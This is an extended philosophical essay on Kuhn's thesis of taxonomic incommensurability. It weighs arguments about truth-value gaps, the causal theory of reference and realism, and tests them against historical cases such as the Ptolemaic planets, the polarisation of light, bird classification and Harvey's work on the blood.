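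Wang explains the gaps using possible worlds, which are ways the world might have been. A community's lexicon determines which possible worlds its members can describe, and therefore which facts are possible from their point of view. A sentence has a truth value in their language if it describes one of those possible facts, and it is true if that fact is actual. When two taxonomies don't match, some sentences of one language describe nothing that counts as possible in the other. Wang argues that communication then breaks down because people can't follow the rule against asserting both a sentence and its negation if the sentence has no truth value.

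This explanation again depends on untranslatability. Wang says that a state of affairs counts as possible for a community only if the community's lexicon can describe it. To prove that a Ptolemaic sentence has no truth value for Copernicans, we would therefore first have to prove that their lexicon can't describe the same state of affairs, which is what Kuhn and his critics were already arguing about. Wang insists that untranslatable sentences need not produce truth-value gaps, and he is right about sentences that would lose only a shade of meaning in translation. But his theory implies a gap if a lexicon can't describe a state of affairs at all.

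### Absolute simultaneity

Wang takes his most precise example from physics. In Newton's theory, every event has a place in a single order of time, so any two events are either simultaneous or not. In Einstein's theory, observers moving relative to one another can disagree about whether distant events are simultaneous, and neither is mistaken.

For example, suppose that by one observer's measurements two flashes of light occur 600,000 kilometres and one second apart. Light travels about 300,000 kilometres in a second, so nothing could get from the first flash to the second in time. Now take another observer who moves at speed v in the direction from the first flash towards the second. If c is the speed of light, the time between the flashes for this observer, in seconds, is

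Δt′ = (1 − 2v/c) / √(1 − v²/c²).

At half the speed of light this is zero, so the flashes are simultaneous for the second observer. At higher speeds it is negative, so the second flash comes first. A physicist who accepts relativity can't say whether the flashes were simultaneous until someone specifies an observer. She may reasonably refuse to call the Newtonian sentence "the flashes were simultaneous" true or false.

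The gap is narrower than Wang's discussion suggests. He says that sentences about which of two events came first also lack truth values in relativity. But by the condition he gives, they lack them only when the events are too far apart for light to travel from one to the other in the time between them. Otherwise all observers agree on the order, so physicists can say that Napoleon's birth preceded his death without specifying an observer.

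It is also debatable whether the remaining sentences lack truth values. If "simultaneous" means "at the same point in the single order of time", a physicist might say that the Newtonian sentence is false because no such order exists. Philosophers have had the same disagreement about "the present king of France is bald". Bertrand Russell called this sentence false because part of what it asserts is that France has a king. P. F. Strawson replied that the speaker presupposes a king, and that when there isn't one, the question of the sentence's truth doesn't arise. Wang follows Strawson in treating absolute time as something the Newtonian sentence presupposes, not something it asserts.

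Whichever view is right, this example doesn't involve cross-cutting kinds, which share some members but not others. Newton treated simultaneity as a relation between two events, while in relativity it also depends on the motion of an observer. If the Newtonian sentence has no truth value, that is because Newtonians presupposed a single order of time, which doesn't exist.

### The Ptolemaic planets

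The sentence "planets revolve about the earth" involves cross-cutting kinds, but it doesn't seem to lack a truth value. A Copernican who knows which seven bodies the Ptolemaic astronomers called planets can check them one by one. The moon travels around the earth and the other six don't, so the sentence is false. The sentence is also false if he uses "planets" in his own sense, because his planets travel around the sun. Other Ptolemaic sentences are true, such as "the moon is a planet that travels around the earth".

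Sankey makes the general point that people can use the natural language around both lexicons to say which sentences of each theory are true.

Wang could reply that the Ptolemaic sentence presupposes that the seven bodies form one natural kind, which Copernicans deny. As Sankey explains, Ptolemy's planets belong to different kinds in the Copernican system and obey different laws. That is a good reason for a Copernican not to use the Ptolemaic word in his own predictions. But a general claim can be false even if it isn't about a natural kind. Some astrologers say that people born under Leo are brave. Someone who rejects astrology can find a few timid people born in early August and conclude that the claim is false. She can do this without believing that Leos have a common nature, as long as she knows who counts as a Leo.

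Ptolemaic usage may not settle every case, so "Jupiter's moons are planets", in the Ptolemaic sense, may be neither true nor false. But then it also lacks a truth value in Ptolemaic astronomy, where Wang's definition requires it to have one.

Wang also makes a mistake in explaining why overlapping kinds cause trouble. He places the earth in the region where the two kinds called "planet" overlap and says that it would fall under two incompatible laws, but the earth is a planet only for Copernicans. Mars is a better example, because both sides call it a planet, but Copernicans expect it to travel around the sun and their opponents expect it to travel around the earth. Yet if these expectations contradict each other, the sentences expressing them must have truth values. Kuhn's reason for the no-overlap principle, that cross-cutting kinds bring conflicting expectations, therefore counts against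 the idea that such kinds produce truth-value gaps.

### Gaps without cross-cutting kinds

Wang's medical example suggests that truth-value gaps don't require overlapping kinds. A traditional Chinese physician says that an excess of yin in the spleen causes a painful spleen. According to Wang, a Western physician would not call this false, because she can't tell what it asserts. Wang says that the two medical theories classify things so differently that their taxonomies have no major overlap. But kinds can cross-cut only if they share members, so the gap probably arises because the sentence presupposes natural forces, yin and yang, that have no place in the Western physician's theory.

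Wang might accept this, since he counts a lexicon among the things a sentence can presuppose. He explains the Newtonian sentence "the mass of a particle does not change with the velocity of the particle" in a similar way. In his view, it has no truth value in relativity because relativity gives up a principle that the sentence presupposes. He thinks a change in the meaning of "mass" would not be enough to leave the sentence without a truth value.

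If failed presuppositions produce the gaps, though, gaps are too common to distinguish incommensurable theories from others. "Anna has stopped smoking" presupposes that Anna used to smoke. If she never did, Strawson's followers will say that the sentence is neither true nor false, even when everyone shares the same lexicon. Wang says that such gaps lead to breakdowns in communication, but Anna can just say that she never smoked.

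A physicist can likewise tell a Newtonian that time has no single order, and the two can then discuss the evidence. To distinguish incommensurable theories from ordinary cases like Anna's, Wang would need a presupposition that one side can't state even to reject it. Absolute time doesn't qualify, because physicists who accept relativity state it whenever they explain what Newton got wrong.

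## Shared reference, theory comparison and realism

"The morning star" and "the evening star" differ in meaning, but both refer to Venus. If one person says that the morning star is larger than the earth and another says that the evening star is smaller, they contradict each other, even if neither knows that they are discussing the same body. In 1967 Israel Scheffler used this distinction between a term's sense (roughly, its meaning) and its reference (what it applies to) against Kuhn and Feyerabend. He argued that two theories whose terms refer to the same things can conflict even if neither can be translated into the other.

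Sankey notes that Kuhn and Feyerabend both replied that reference also changes in the cases that interested them. "Planet" is clearly such a case. Their critics therefore needed to explain what fixes a word's reference and how that reference could survive a scientific revolution.

### The causal theory and "water"

On an older view, a word refers to whatever fits the description that speakers associate with it. Reference is then fragile, because scientists who revise their description of a thing may stop referring to it. In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed an alternative, the causal theory of reference. For a word like "water" it works as follows:

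1. Someone introduces the word in the presence of a sample. Kripke called this a baptism.
2. The word then applies to the sample and to everything else of the same kind. What counts as the same kind depends on the inner nature of the stuff, whatever anyone believes about it.
3. Later speakers learn the word from earlier ones, and this chain connects their use to the original sample.

If this is right, a chemist who thinks water is an element and a chemist who thinks it is a compound disagree about the same substance.

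Putnam supported the theory with a story about Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes has a long chemical formula, which he abbreviates as XYZ. XYZ looks like water and quenches thirst. Putnam thought visitors from Earth would at first call it water, then correct themselves once they had analysed it. Nobody on either planet could have done the analysis in 1750, but Putnam held that even then "water" applied to H2O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. Speakers on the two planets would have given the same descriptions, so their descriptions can't explain why the word applied to different liquids.

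### Redubbing

Kuhn admired much of the causal theory of reference. McDowell, in *Thomas Kuhn and the Causal Theory of Reference*, collects passages where he calls it a great advance and a useful way of tracing continuities between successive theories. In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, Kuhn granted that the theory comes very close to working for "gold", because the samples that people have always called gold are almost exactly those with atomic number 79.

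Kuhn was more critical of Putnam's Twin Earth example. Modern chemistry rules out a substance like XYZ, with such a complicated formula and nearly all the properties of water, since among other things it would be too heavy to evaporate at ordinary temperatures. Astronauts who found XYZ in the lakes should therefore report that something is badly wrong with chemical theory. Kuhn is right about XYZ, but Putnam needs only two substances that people in 1750 couldn't tell apart, and there are real examples. Carvers and traders used the word "jade" for two chemically different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which nobody distinguished until 1863. But this example doesn't help Putnam much, because people went on calling both minerals jade.

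Kuhn's objection about water itself is more serious. To pick out what chemists in 1750 called "water", a modern chemist needs two properties, being H2O and being liquid. Kuhn asks why we should stop at two. Answering him requires deciding which properties are essential to a kind, which the causal theory was supposed to make unnecessary.

The underlying problem is that a sample belongs to many kinds at once. The contents of a glass are a sample of H2O, of liquid H2O and of liquids in general, and pointing at the glass doesn't settle which of these kinds is being named. Sankey quotes a similar example from the philosopher Kim Sterelny, in which a visitor to Mars meets a catlike creature and calls it a "schmat". The creature is a physical object, an animal, a member of some species and perhaps a juvenile female, and the word could refer to any of these kinds.

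Kuhn concluded that communities name their kinds again and again. Teachers pass a word on with a set of standard examples, but the set changes over time, and the original sample has no special authority. Some changes are small, as when refiners learn to detect impurities in gold. Others affect several words at once. Before Newton, a spinning wheel was a standard example of motion without a force. When Newtonians reclassified steady straight-line motion as force-free, they had to reclassify the wheel's motion as forced. Kuhn held that naming a thing also places it in a system of kinds, and that the name has a fixed reference only while that system lasts.

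This seems right about "planet". Suppose an ancient astronomer introduced the word by pointing at all seven of Ptolemy's planets. Two of these, the sun and Mars, share no inner nature that would separate them from the other stars and the earth. If he had happened to point only at Mars and Jupiter, a causal theorist might say that "planet" had always referred to the Copernican planets, and that everyone who called the sun a planet misapplied the word. It would be strange if the reference of a word that astronomers used for centuries depended on where somebody once pointed. In a passage from his last manuscript that McDowell quotes, Kuhn says that the causal theory traces individual bodies, such as the earth, the sun and Venus, through the Copernican revolution very well but can't do the same for the kind planet.

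Kuukkanen (2010), in *Kuhn on Essentialism and the Causal Theory of Reference*, defends Kuhn on this point. A single essential property may be necessary for belonging to a kind without being sufficient, as with H2O and the water of 1750. On Kuhn's account, a kind term's extension depends instead on what speakers have learned to treat as similar to the kind's members and what as different. Kuukkanen considers this a peculiar version of the older theory that descriptions fix reference. McDowell objects that Kuhn's speakers need to share only the resulting way of grouping things, not any description.

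### Comparison without translation

Sankey defends a modified causal theory of reference. He accepts that reference sometimes changes. "Electron", for example, named the unit of electric charge before it named a particle. The pure causal theory also gives the wrong result for phlogiston, because if someone pointed at a fire and introduced "phlogiston" as the name of whatever causes burning, the word would refer to oxygen. Sankey therefore combines causes with descriptions. The visitor to Mars has to specify that "schmat" names a species, and a scientist who names something unobservable has to say roughly what it does. Later use can also shift a word to a new kind if people keep applying it to members of that kind.

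On this theory, many terms, but not all, keep their reference through a revolution. In *The Demise of the Incommensurability Thesis*, Sankey argues that theories can conflict even over terms whose reference changes, provided the terms' extensions overlap. For example, the Ptolemaic and Copernican kinds called "planet" both include Mars, so Ptolemaic and Copernican beliefs about planets conflict over how Mars moves.

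Overlap between kinds doesn't guarantee that claims about them conflict, however. That depends on which members the claims concern. Suppose that in 1600 a Ptolemaic astronomer says "no planet has a moon" and a Copernican says "some planet has a moon". The Copernican is thinking of the earth, which the Ptolemaic astronomer doesn't count as a planet, so for all either of them knows, both sentences are true. When Galileo found moons around Jupiter ten years later, the Ptolemaic sentence turned out to be false, because Jupiter is a planet in both senses.

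### A test with a telescope

The two astronomers can also test their theories against a single observation, the shape of Venus seen through a telescope. To do so, they need to agree that Venus shines only by reflected sunlight, so that the side facing the sun is bright and the other side is dark.

The Ptolemaic astronomer reasons that Venus is a planet and so travels around the earth. In the usual Ptolemaic order, its whole path lies nearer to us than the sun, and Venus always stays close to the sun's direction in the sky. Its bright side would then face mostly away from us, so he predicts that Venus will never appear more than half lit.

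The Copernican reasons that Venus is a planet and so travels around the sun, on a smaller orbit than the earth's. He therefore predicts that Venus will sometimes appear almost fully lit, when it is on the far side of the sun with its bright side towards us.

Ptolemy and Copernicus predict the same variation in the apparent size of Venus, so measuring it wouldn't decide between them. Venus's distance from the sun is about 0.72 of the earth's, so for Copernicus its distance from the earth varies between 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 and 1 + 0.72 = 1.72 times the earth's distance from the sun. Venus should therefore look about six times as wide at its nearest as at its farthest. Ptolemy gets the same factor because his Venus moves on a small circle whose centre goes around the earth, and that circle has the same proportions. But when Venus looks smallest, it should be a crescent or invisible according to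 Ptolemy and nearly round according to Copernicus.

In the last months of 1610 Galileo watched Venus change from a small, nearly round disc to a half disc and then to a large crescent, which showed that the Ptolemaic prediction was wrong.

Both astronomers used the word "planet" in their reasoning, each in his own sense, but neither prediction contains it. An observer can check the predictions knowing only which object is Venus and what "half lit" means. Kuhn wrote in his last manuscript, in a passage McDowell quotes, that people who can't state two competing beliefs in one language can't compare them directly with observational evidence. That could be true only of the general beliefs about planets. We can compare their consequences for Venus directly with the evidence, and a general belief needs revising if its consequence is false.

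Galileo's observation of the phases of Venus didn't show that Copernicus was right, because the astronomer Tycho Brahe's system predicts the same phases. In that system, Venus and the other planets travel around the sun while the sun travels around the earth. But this is the ordinary problem that more than one theory can fit the evidence, and it would arise even if everyone agreed about what a planet is.

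### Whether the later thesis gives up too much

If theories can be compared in this way, it isn't obvious why it should matter that they can't be translated into each other. Sankey grants that one theory's special vocabulary may sometimes have no translation in another's, but he thinks such cases are of little interest. If that is all incommensurability amounts to, he writes, "one wonders what all the fuss was about". Scientists can still understand each other and choose rationally between the theories, and later theories can still add to what we know about things that earlier ones referred to.

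McDowell denies that Kuhn weakened his thesis. He points to examples in the 1962 book that make no sense if a revolution changes the meaning of every word. Kuhn wrote there that long before Lavoisier had any part in discovering oxygen, he was convinced that burning bodies absorb part of the atmosphere. Lavoisier's later work answered a question he could already ask in the old vocabulary. Likewise, followers of Newton and Einstein mean different things by "mass", but they agree on what Mercury is and what its perihelion is (the point of its orbit closest to the sun).

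These examples are good evidence that Kuhn never thought translation failed everywhere, but they don't show that he gave nothing up. In a note to *Dubbing and Redubbing*, Kuhn says that his original discussion also described non-linguistic forms of incommensurability, and that he now considers this an overextension. He had failed to see that scientists acquire much of the apparently non-linguistic part along with their language. Learning to measure forces with a spring balance, for example, is part of learning the word "force". The later thesis therefore covers disagreements over instruments, but it is harder to see how it could cover disagreements over which problems a theory ought to solve. McDowell may well be right about how many words Kuhn thought were affected, and Sankey about how little now follows for the choice between theories.

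### Whether the shared objects depend on the taxonomy

Andersen (2006), in *How to recognize intruders in your niche*, argues that those who appeal to shared reference ignore Kuhn's premises. Kuhn later held that incommensurability separates neighbouring specialties as well as rival theories. Andersen asks why, in that case, the oxygen and phlogiston theories competed while astrophysics and immunology do not. The obvious explanation is that only the two chemical theories were about the same things. According to Andersen, Kuhn can't accept this explanation as causal theorists understand it, because they assume that objects and their similarities exist before anyone classifies them. Kuhn asked instead whether the world might be "a product of a mutual accommodation between experience and language".

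Paul Hoyningen-Huene distinguished the phenomenal world, which a community perceives and divides up with its concepts, from a fixed world-in-itself that nobody can know. On Kuhn's behalf, he suggested that rival theories are aimed at roughly the same part of the world-in-itself. Andersen replies that we can't establish this, because we have no access to the world-in-itself. She proposes that two theories compete when their phenomenal worlds overlap, and explains this overlap by the features each community uses to recognise its objects.

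Sankey (2009), in *Scientific realism and the semantic incommensurability thesis*, answers the charge of begging the question with a dilemma. If the incommensurability thesis assumes that we can't refer to a mind-independent world, it begs the question against realists, who think we can. If it doesn't, realists may use shared reference to answer it. The dilemma leaves out one possibility, which Hoyningen-Huene and Eric Oberheim defend. They say that Kuhn found incommensurability in the historical record and then inferred the metaphysics as its best explanation. Sankey replies that Kuhn actually experienced coming to understand a text after failing to understand it. The reply is convincing as far as that episode goes, since we can explain Kuhn's early trouble with Aristotle as a misreading of some words, without supposing an unknowable world.

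Andersen seems to be right about what Kuhn believed, but her objection doesn't affect the telescope test, which requires only that both astronomers can point their telescopes at Venus. Kuhn agreed that Venus can be traced through the revolution. The objection matters more for the claim that kinds exist independently of us. Oberheim and Hoyningen-Huene (2009), in *Reference, ontological replacement and Neo-Kantianism*, accuse Sankey of conflating these two issues. They argue that scientists refer to specific objects when they test theories, but the theories are about kinds, and the real threat to realism is that successive theories reclassify the objects.

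### One correct taxonomy, several or none

Kuhn believed that statements are true or false within a lexicon, but that the lexicon itself is a convention and so can't be either. In his view, a community can justify adopting a new lexicon only on pragmatic grounds. He also denied that our statements about force and motion are closer to the truth than Aristotle's, because no common lexicon can express both. Sankey objects that the conventions of a language don't determine whether what people say in it is true. Convention settles that "planet" no longer covers the sun, for example, but not that Venus travels around the sun. In *Taxonomic incommensurability*, Sankey (1998) concludes that a scientific realist can accept the thesis that theories have untranslatable taxonomies while rejecting what Kuhn inferred about truth and reality.

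That leaves the question of whether the Copernican taxonomy is more correct than Ptolemy's or only more convenient. Hacking read Kuhn as a nominalist, someone who thinks that individual things exist independently of us but their division into kinds does not. On this reading, the sun, the earth and Mars were the same bodies before and after Copernicus, but astronomers came to work in a world of new kinds. This makes sense of Kuhn's puzzling remarks that the world both changes and stays the same in a revolution. It also implies that no taxonomy is the correct one, because nature contains no kinds for a taxonomy to match.

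Kuhn resisted this reading in *Afterwords* because the referents of words such as "force" are not individuals already there to be sorted. A nominalist also has to explain why some taxonomies work much better than others, as the Copernican one did when astronomers discovered Uranus. The nominalist can answer that Uranus really resembles Mars and Jupiter in the relevant ways. But then one taxonomy can capture real resemblances better than another, which is most of what a realist about kinds claims.

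Pluralists hold that cross-cutting taxonomies can each capture real kinds. Khalidi, for example, thinks the classifications of insects and of parasites both do. Atencia Conde-Pumpido, in *Una interpretación pluralista de la posición filosófica de Thomas Kuhn*, argues that pluralism suits Kuhn's philosophy of science better than the Kantian reading does. If pluralism is true, two taxonomies can cross-cut without either being mistaken.

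Some planetary scientists, for example, count any body as a planet if it is massive enough to be round but too small to shine as a star. This kind partially overlaps with "satellite". Our moon belongs to both, Mars is only a planet, and Phobos, a small lumpy moon of Mars, is only a satellite. People who study orbits need to know what goes around what, while people who study the geology of round bodies often don't need to. Each kind supports expectations that the other doesn't, so it would be odd to insist that one of them must be unreal.

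A pluralist can still say that some taxonomies are wrong for a given purpose. Ptolemy's seven planets all appear to move against the fixed stars, but they share this feature partly because we observe them from Earth. The moon appears to move because it travels around us, and the sun because we travel around it, so no single explanation covers all seven. The Copernican kind was better for explaining the motions of these bodies. Pluralism therefore allows for progress in classification. It is also compatible with Sankey's realism, which requires a mind-independent world that scientists can refer to, but not a single right way to sort it.

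## Evidence from the history of science and from studies of naming

If Kuhn's thesis is right, scientists whose theories sort things into cross-cutting kinds should misunderstand one another, and people in general should resist putting one thing into two kinds unless one kind includes the other. Historians have studied the first prediction, and psychologists have studied something close to the second.

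### Two ways of sorting light

A crystal of Iceland spar splits a beam of light in two, so we see two images of a candle through it. With ordinary light, the images stay equally bright as we turn the crystal. In 1808 the French physicist Étienne-Louis Malus looked through such a crystal at sunlight reflected from a window and found that the brightness of each image changed as he turned it. He called this kind of light polarised. When light is completely polarised, one of the images disappears at certain angles of the crystal.

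Buchwald (2016), in *Thomas Kuhn*, describes how physicists came to classify beams of light in two incompatible ways. Buchwald thinks their deeper disagreement was about whether a beam is a collection of separate rays, which one could in principle count, or a surface moving through space. The more familiar account is that they disagreed about whether light was a stream of particles or a wave.

Ray theorists thought each ray had sides, rather like a flat ribbon. In a polarised beam all the ribbons lie the same way, in an unpolarised beam they lie every way, and a partially polarised beam is a mixture of the two. Augustin Fresnel, who developed the wave theory, came to think that light vibrates across its direction of travel. For him a beam is polarised if the vibration is regular, whether it follows a line, a circle or an ellipse. If a ray theorist has only a crystal to test with, the two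 sides will sort beams as follows:

| Beam | Images as the crystal turns | Ray theorist | Wave theorist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibrates along a line | One disappears at some positions | Polarised | Polarised |
| Vibrates in a circle | Always equally bright | Unpolarised | Polarised |
| Vibrates in an ellipse | Brightness varies, but neither disappears | Partially polarised | Polarised |
| Direct sunlight | Always equally bright | Unpolarised | Unpolarised |

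The ray theorist's "unpolarised" partially overlaps the wave theorist's "polarised". Circularly polarised light falls under both terms, sunlight only under the ray theorist's "unpolarised", and linearly polarised light only under the wave theorist's "polarised".

The ray theorist isn't being careless when he calls elliptical light partially polarised. Suppose the beam has brightness A along the long axis of the ellipse and B along the short one. When the crystal is at angle θ, the brightness of one image is

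A cos²θ + B sin²θ = B + (A − B) cos²θ.

A mixture of polarised light of brightness P and unpolarised light of brightness U gives one image a brightness of U/2 + P cos²θ, because the crystal divides the unpolarised part equally between the images. If P = A − B and U = 2B, this equals the brightness for an elliptical beam, A cos²θ + B sin²θ, at every angle. In *On Light*, the astronomer John Herschel recommends studying partially polarised beams by turning a doubly refracting prism until the contrast between the images is greatest. That test can't distinguish an elliptical beam from a mixture with these values of P and U.

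Fresnel's rhomb, a glass block that delays one component of the vibration by a quarter of a wave, separates circularly polarised light from sunlight, which ray theorists had put in one kind. Circularly polarised light comes out of the rhomb vibrating along a line, so when we view it through a doubly refracting crystal and turn the crystal, one of the two images disappears. Sunlight comes out still unpolarised, so both images remain.

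### What went wrong, and what both sides kept

According to Buchwald, a physicist who tried to argue against the rival scheme, or even to borrow its results, inevitably used it in a way that broke the relations among its kinds. This could happen with polarisation. If a wave theorist says that a beam is completely polarised, a ray theorist will expect one image to disappear as he turns the crystal. If both images stay equally bright, he will appear to have refuted the claim.

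But both physicists can see that the images are equally bright, and they can describe the crystal, its position and the path of the beam in the same words. Buchwald and Smith's *Incommensurability and the Discontinuity of Evidence* treats the transition as a prototype of incommensurability because the evidence for the ray theory of polarisation did not carry over to wave optics. The evidence for ordinary geometric optics, which covers reflection and refraction among other things, did carry over, even though Fresnel had changed the fundamental account of light. This fits Kuhn's claim that incommensurability is local.

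Buchwald also thinks instruments give scientists a way to judge a taxonomy. An instrument sorts things into kinds, and a new instrument may produce something that doesn't fit the existing ones. When certain crystals produced unfamiliar patterns of coloured rings, physicists could add a new class of crystals without disturbing the rest of the taxonomy. But if new devices often make a taxonomy break down, Buchwald considers it objectively weak and thinks it will probably lose its supporters. The ray theorist's failure to anticipate the rhomb would count against him even if he never learned to think in terms of waves.

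Buchwald's study of optics is probably the best historical evidence for Kuhn's later thesis, because it identifies particular kinds and a particular sort of mistake. But it isn't independent evidence. Buchwald had been Kuhn's student and research assistant, he wrote his original paper on the case at Kuhn's urging, and its diagram of the kinds of light came out of their conversations. He does differ from Kuhn in places. He found no crisis in optics when Thomas Young proposed his wave theory, although Kuhn described one in his 1962 book, and he isn't certain that the account of kinds applies to sciences without laboratory apparatus.

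The two taxonomies also took time to settle. *The Wave Theory*, a set of university lecture notes, reports an early proposal by Fresnel that unpolarised light vibrates along its direction of travel and that partially polarised light falls between the extremes. The table above therefore compares the taxonomies at only one stage.

The case doesn't show that either side's statements were untranslatable. A wave theorist can define the ray theorist's "unpolarised" as "giving two images that stay equally bright as the crystal turns". This definition covers both sunlight and circularly polarised light, as the ray theorist's own test did. Physicists made these mistakes because they read a familiar word in their own sense, and a description of the test could have corrected them.

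### Screamers, ducks and gulls

Andersen, Barker and Chen, in *The Cognitive Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, use the history of bird classification as another example. They represent a kind by a "frame", which they took from the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou. A frame lists a thing's attributes and the values each can have. In a simplified version of seventeenth-century ornithology, a bird's beak is round or pointed and its feet are webbed or clawed. That allows four combinations, but ornithologists used only two. Water birds had round beaks and webbed feet, and land birds had pointed beaks and clawed feet.

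The screamers of South America have pointed beaks and some webbing between their toes, so they fitted neither kind. In the 1830s the Swedish zoologist Carl Sundevall put such birds among the waders, in a group separate from the swimmers and the fowl-like birds. He kept the old attributes and added others, such as details of the wing feathers. The new combination fitted within the old frame, so ornithologists could see what he had changed and why.

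A more serious change followed Darwin. Zoologists now wanted their groups to reflect descent, and resemblances that came from living in similar places could mislead them. In the 1890s Hans Gadow compared birds by dozens of characters, including the bones of the palate and the coils of the intestine. He put screamers in one order with ducks and geese. His order partially overlaps Sundevall's swimmers:

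| Birds | Sundevall's swimmers | Gadow's order of ducks and screamers |
|---|---|---|
| Ducks, geese | Yes | Yes |
| Gulls | Yes | No |
| Screamers | No | Yes |

A follower of Sundevall who heard that screamers belong with ducks could easily take this as a claim about how screamers live or what their feet are like, and reject it. He and Gadow could also disagree about evidence, because a similarity in the intestines counts for a great deal in Gadow's classification and very little in Sundevall's.

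Ornithologists on both sides could still examine the same dead screamer and agree on how to describe its feet, beak and gut. Xiang Chen drew on this in *The "Platforms" for Comparing Incommensurable Taxonomies* (2002) to argue that ornithologists could compare the taxonomies rationally because they kept compatible lists of attributes, and that people's general preference for classifying by body parts helped them do so. The bird case is therefore weaker evidence of failed communication than the optics case. It is mainly a reconstruction of how the classifications differed, and a good demonstration that zoologists can compare cross-cutting kinds.

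A review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* praises its account of concepts but suggests that philosophers should "stop using the term [incommensurability] altogether". That seems too hasty for the optics case, where the term refers to a specific relation between kinds that led to specific errors. The suggestion is fairer for the bird taxonomies, because once we have said which attributes each zoologist used and which birds he grouped together, it isn't clear what calling the taxonomies incommensurable adds.

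### Mizrahi's objections

Even if these two cases are genuine, they don't establish a general thesis about scientific change. Mizrahi argues in *Kuhn's Incommensurability Thesis* that nothing else does either. He takes Kuhn's supporters to reason that two theories are taxonomically commensurable only if their shared terms refer to the same things, and that the theories are incommensurable because their terms don't do so.

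Mizrahi objects that a word can change its reference without making theories incommensurable. Zoologists use "kid" for a young goat and other people use it for a child, but nobody thinks zoology and ordinary speech are incommensurable. A term can also disappear without this effect. Designers of desktop computers used "WIMP" for an interface with windows, icons, menus and a pointer. Designers of tablets dropped the term, though the same principles of computing apply to both machines. He thinks even phlogiston and oxygen could have coexisted. Chemists could have explained why some metals gain weight when heated in air by saying that a metal loses phlogiston and gains oxygen.

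Mizrahi is right that a change of reference isn't enough for incommensurability, and the "kid" example refutes the argument he sets out. But Kuhn had a better argument, based on partial overlap between kinds, and none of these examples tests it. No goat is a child, so the two kinds called "kid" don't overlap, and one lexicon can contain both. "WIMP" disappeared without any rival kind taking over some of its members. Phlogiston and oxygen were supposed to be different substances, so those two kinds don't overlap either.

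Kindi (2015) answers the example differently in *The Role of Evidence in Judging Kuhn's Model*. Kindi argues that when Kuhn calls theories incompatible, he means that neither can be derived from the other and that their taxonomies don't match, not that they can't coexist. Utilitarianism and Darwinism classify human beings differently, and a person can accept both. Conflict arises only where people want a single account. A court, for example, has to give its verdict in legal terms, whatever a psychologist might say about the defendant. Mizrahi therefore can't infer that two taxonomies are commensurable from the fact that they can coexist. This correction is fair and fits Khalidi's view that many cross-cutting taxonomies are not rivals.

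### Harvey and the blood vessels

Mizrahi also objects to generalising from examples. He says that even if a few famous revolutions fit Kuhn's description, other episodes show continuity, and he describes one from the history of medicine.

The physician Galen taught in the second century that the veins and arteries form two separate systems, and that blood passes between them through pores in the wall dividing the heart. In the sixteenth century Andreas Vesalius looked for these pores and found none. Realdo Colombo then argued that the blood travels through the lungs instead. William Harvey later worked out that blood circulates through the whole body, which required connections between the arteries and veins, known as anastomoses, but he never saw them. After his death Marcello Malpighi found them with a microscope in the lungs of frogs. Mizrahi concludes that physicians kept working on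 the same problems and later revived an old concept to supplement the new theory. He says the episode shows how much the conclusion depends on which episodes one picks, and he doesn't offer it as a refutation.

Patton (2015), in *Incommensurability and the Bonfire of the Meta-Theories*, replies that Kuhn never claimed that every change of theory involves incommensurability. He claimed it only for paradigm shifts, and if an existing concept solved the existing problems, the change was not a paradigm shift. Patton admits that the reply may look ad hoc but says that definitions work this way in an explanatory project. But then continuity never counts against Kuhn, because any episode that shows it is by definition not a paradigm shift. Mizrahi reasonably asks what would count as a paradigm shift if the change from seeing the heart as a furnace to seeing it as a pump does not.

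Patton defends Kuhn's account of how a paradigm limits which problems scientists can solve and which propositions make sense to them, but she thinks he was wrong to extend incommensurability to language use in general. Her *Kuhn, Pedagogy, and Practice* again locates the best version of the idea in how scientists train. She therefore defends Kuhn's 1962 position but gives up much of what he later wrote about lexicons.

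Kindi thinks both of them are looking for the wrong sort of support. On her reading, Kuhn argued from first principles. An anomaly is something that the old theory rules out and the new theory treats as normal, so the new theory can't be derived from the old one. If so, historical examples of continuity are irrelevant. But this argument doesn't establish taxonomic incommensurability, because an anomaly can disappear without any change in kinds. Johannes Kepler removed persistent errors in the predicted positions of Mars by replacing circles with an ellipse. The old account of the orbit ruled out what the new one treated as normal, yet Kepler and Copernicus counted the same six bodies as planets.

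Marcum (2015), in *What's the Support for Kuhn's Incommensurability Thesis?*, proposes that the historian's experience of discovery, such as Kuhn's own struggle to understand Aristotle, supports the thesis more persuasively than argument does. Mizrahi (2015), in *A Reply to James Marcum's "What's the Support for Kuhn's Incommensurability Thesis?"*, answers that people can have such an experience and be wrong, as René Blondlot was when he felt sure he had discovered N-rays, which don't exist.

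Marcum disagrees with Patton about the blood vessels. He regards Harvey's work as revolutionary because its terms and Galen's are "non-overlapping and thereby taxonomically incommensurable". This almost reverses Kuhn's condition, in which incommensurability comes from kinds that overlap.

The episode contains kinds that partially overlap, although neither side of the debate uses them. In a passage that Mizrahi quotes, Colombo says that the "artery-like vein" carries blood to the lungs and the "vein-like artery" brings it back. The "artery-like vein" is now called the pulmonary artery. Galen's followers classed it as a vein because it leaves the right side of the heart, which belonged to their venous system. Modern anatomists class it as an artery because it carries blood away from the heart. The pulmonary artery therefore belongs to both kinds, Galenic vein and modern artery, while the vena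 cava belongs only to the first and the aorta only to the second.

This cross-cutting caused little trouble. Colombo described his new route for the blood in the old vocabulary, and a modern reader needs one sentence of explanation to follow him. When Jean Riolan defended anastomoses against Harvey, Harvey replied that nobody had ever been able to make them visible. Both men understood the word but disagreed about whether the things existed. Mizrahi's example is therefore stronger evidence than he takes it to be. It suggests that kinds can cross-cut during a major scientific change without stopping anyone from saying what they need to say.

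### What the thesis could explain

In *Each Kuhn Mutually Incommensurable*, a review of a later collection that includes Mizrahi's paper, Bryant (2018) credits him with exposing the dubious assumptions on which arguments for the thesis would depend. His most useful contribution may be to ask, in *A Reply to Patton's "Incommensurability and the Bonfire of the Meta-Theories"* (Mizrahi 2015), what taxonomic incommensurability is supposed to explain and whether it does so better than the alternatives. He says it can't explain scientific revolutions because it is supposed to be a mark of them.

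In the optics case, cross-cutting kinds might explain why competent physicists misapplied a rival scheme by assuming that its terms excluded the same things as their own. A competing explanation is that people handle any unfamiliar theory badly, especially one they dislike. To decide between these, a historian would have to compare disputes in which the kinds partially overlap with disputes in which one side merely draws finer distinctions. If the disputes over overlapping kinds produced many more mistakes, that would support Kuhn's account.

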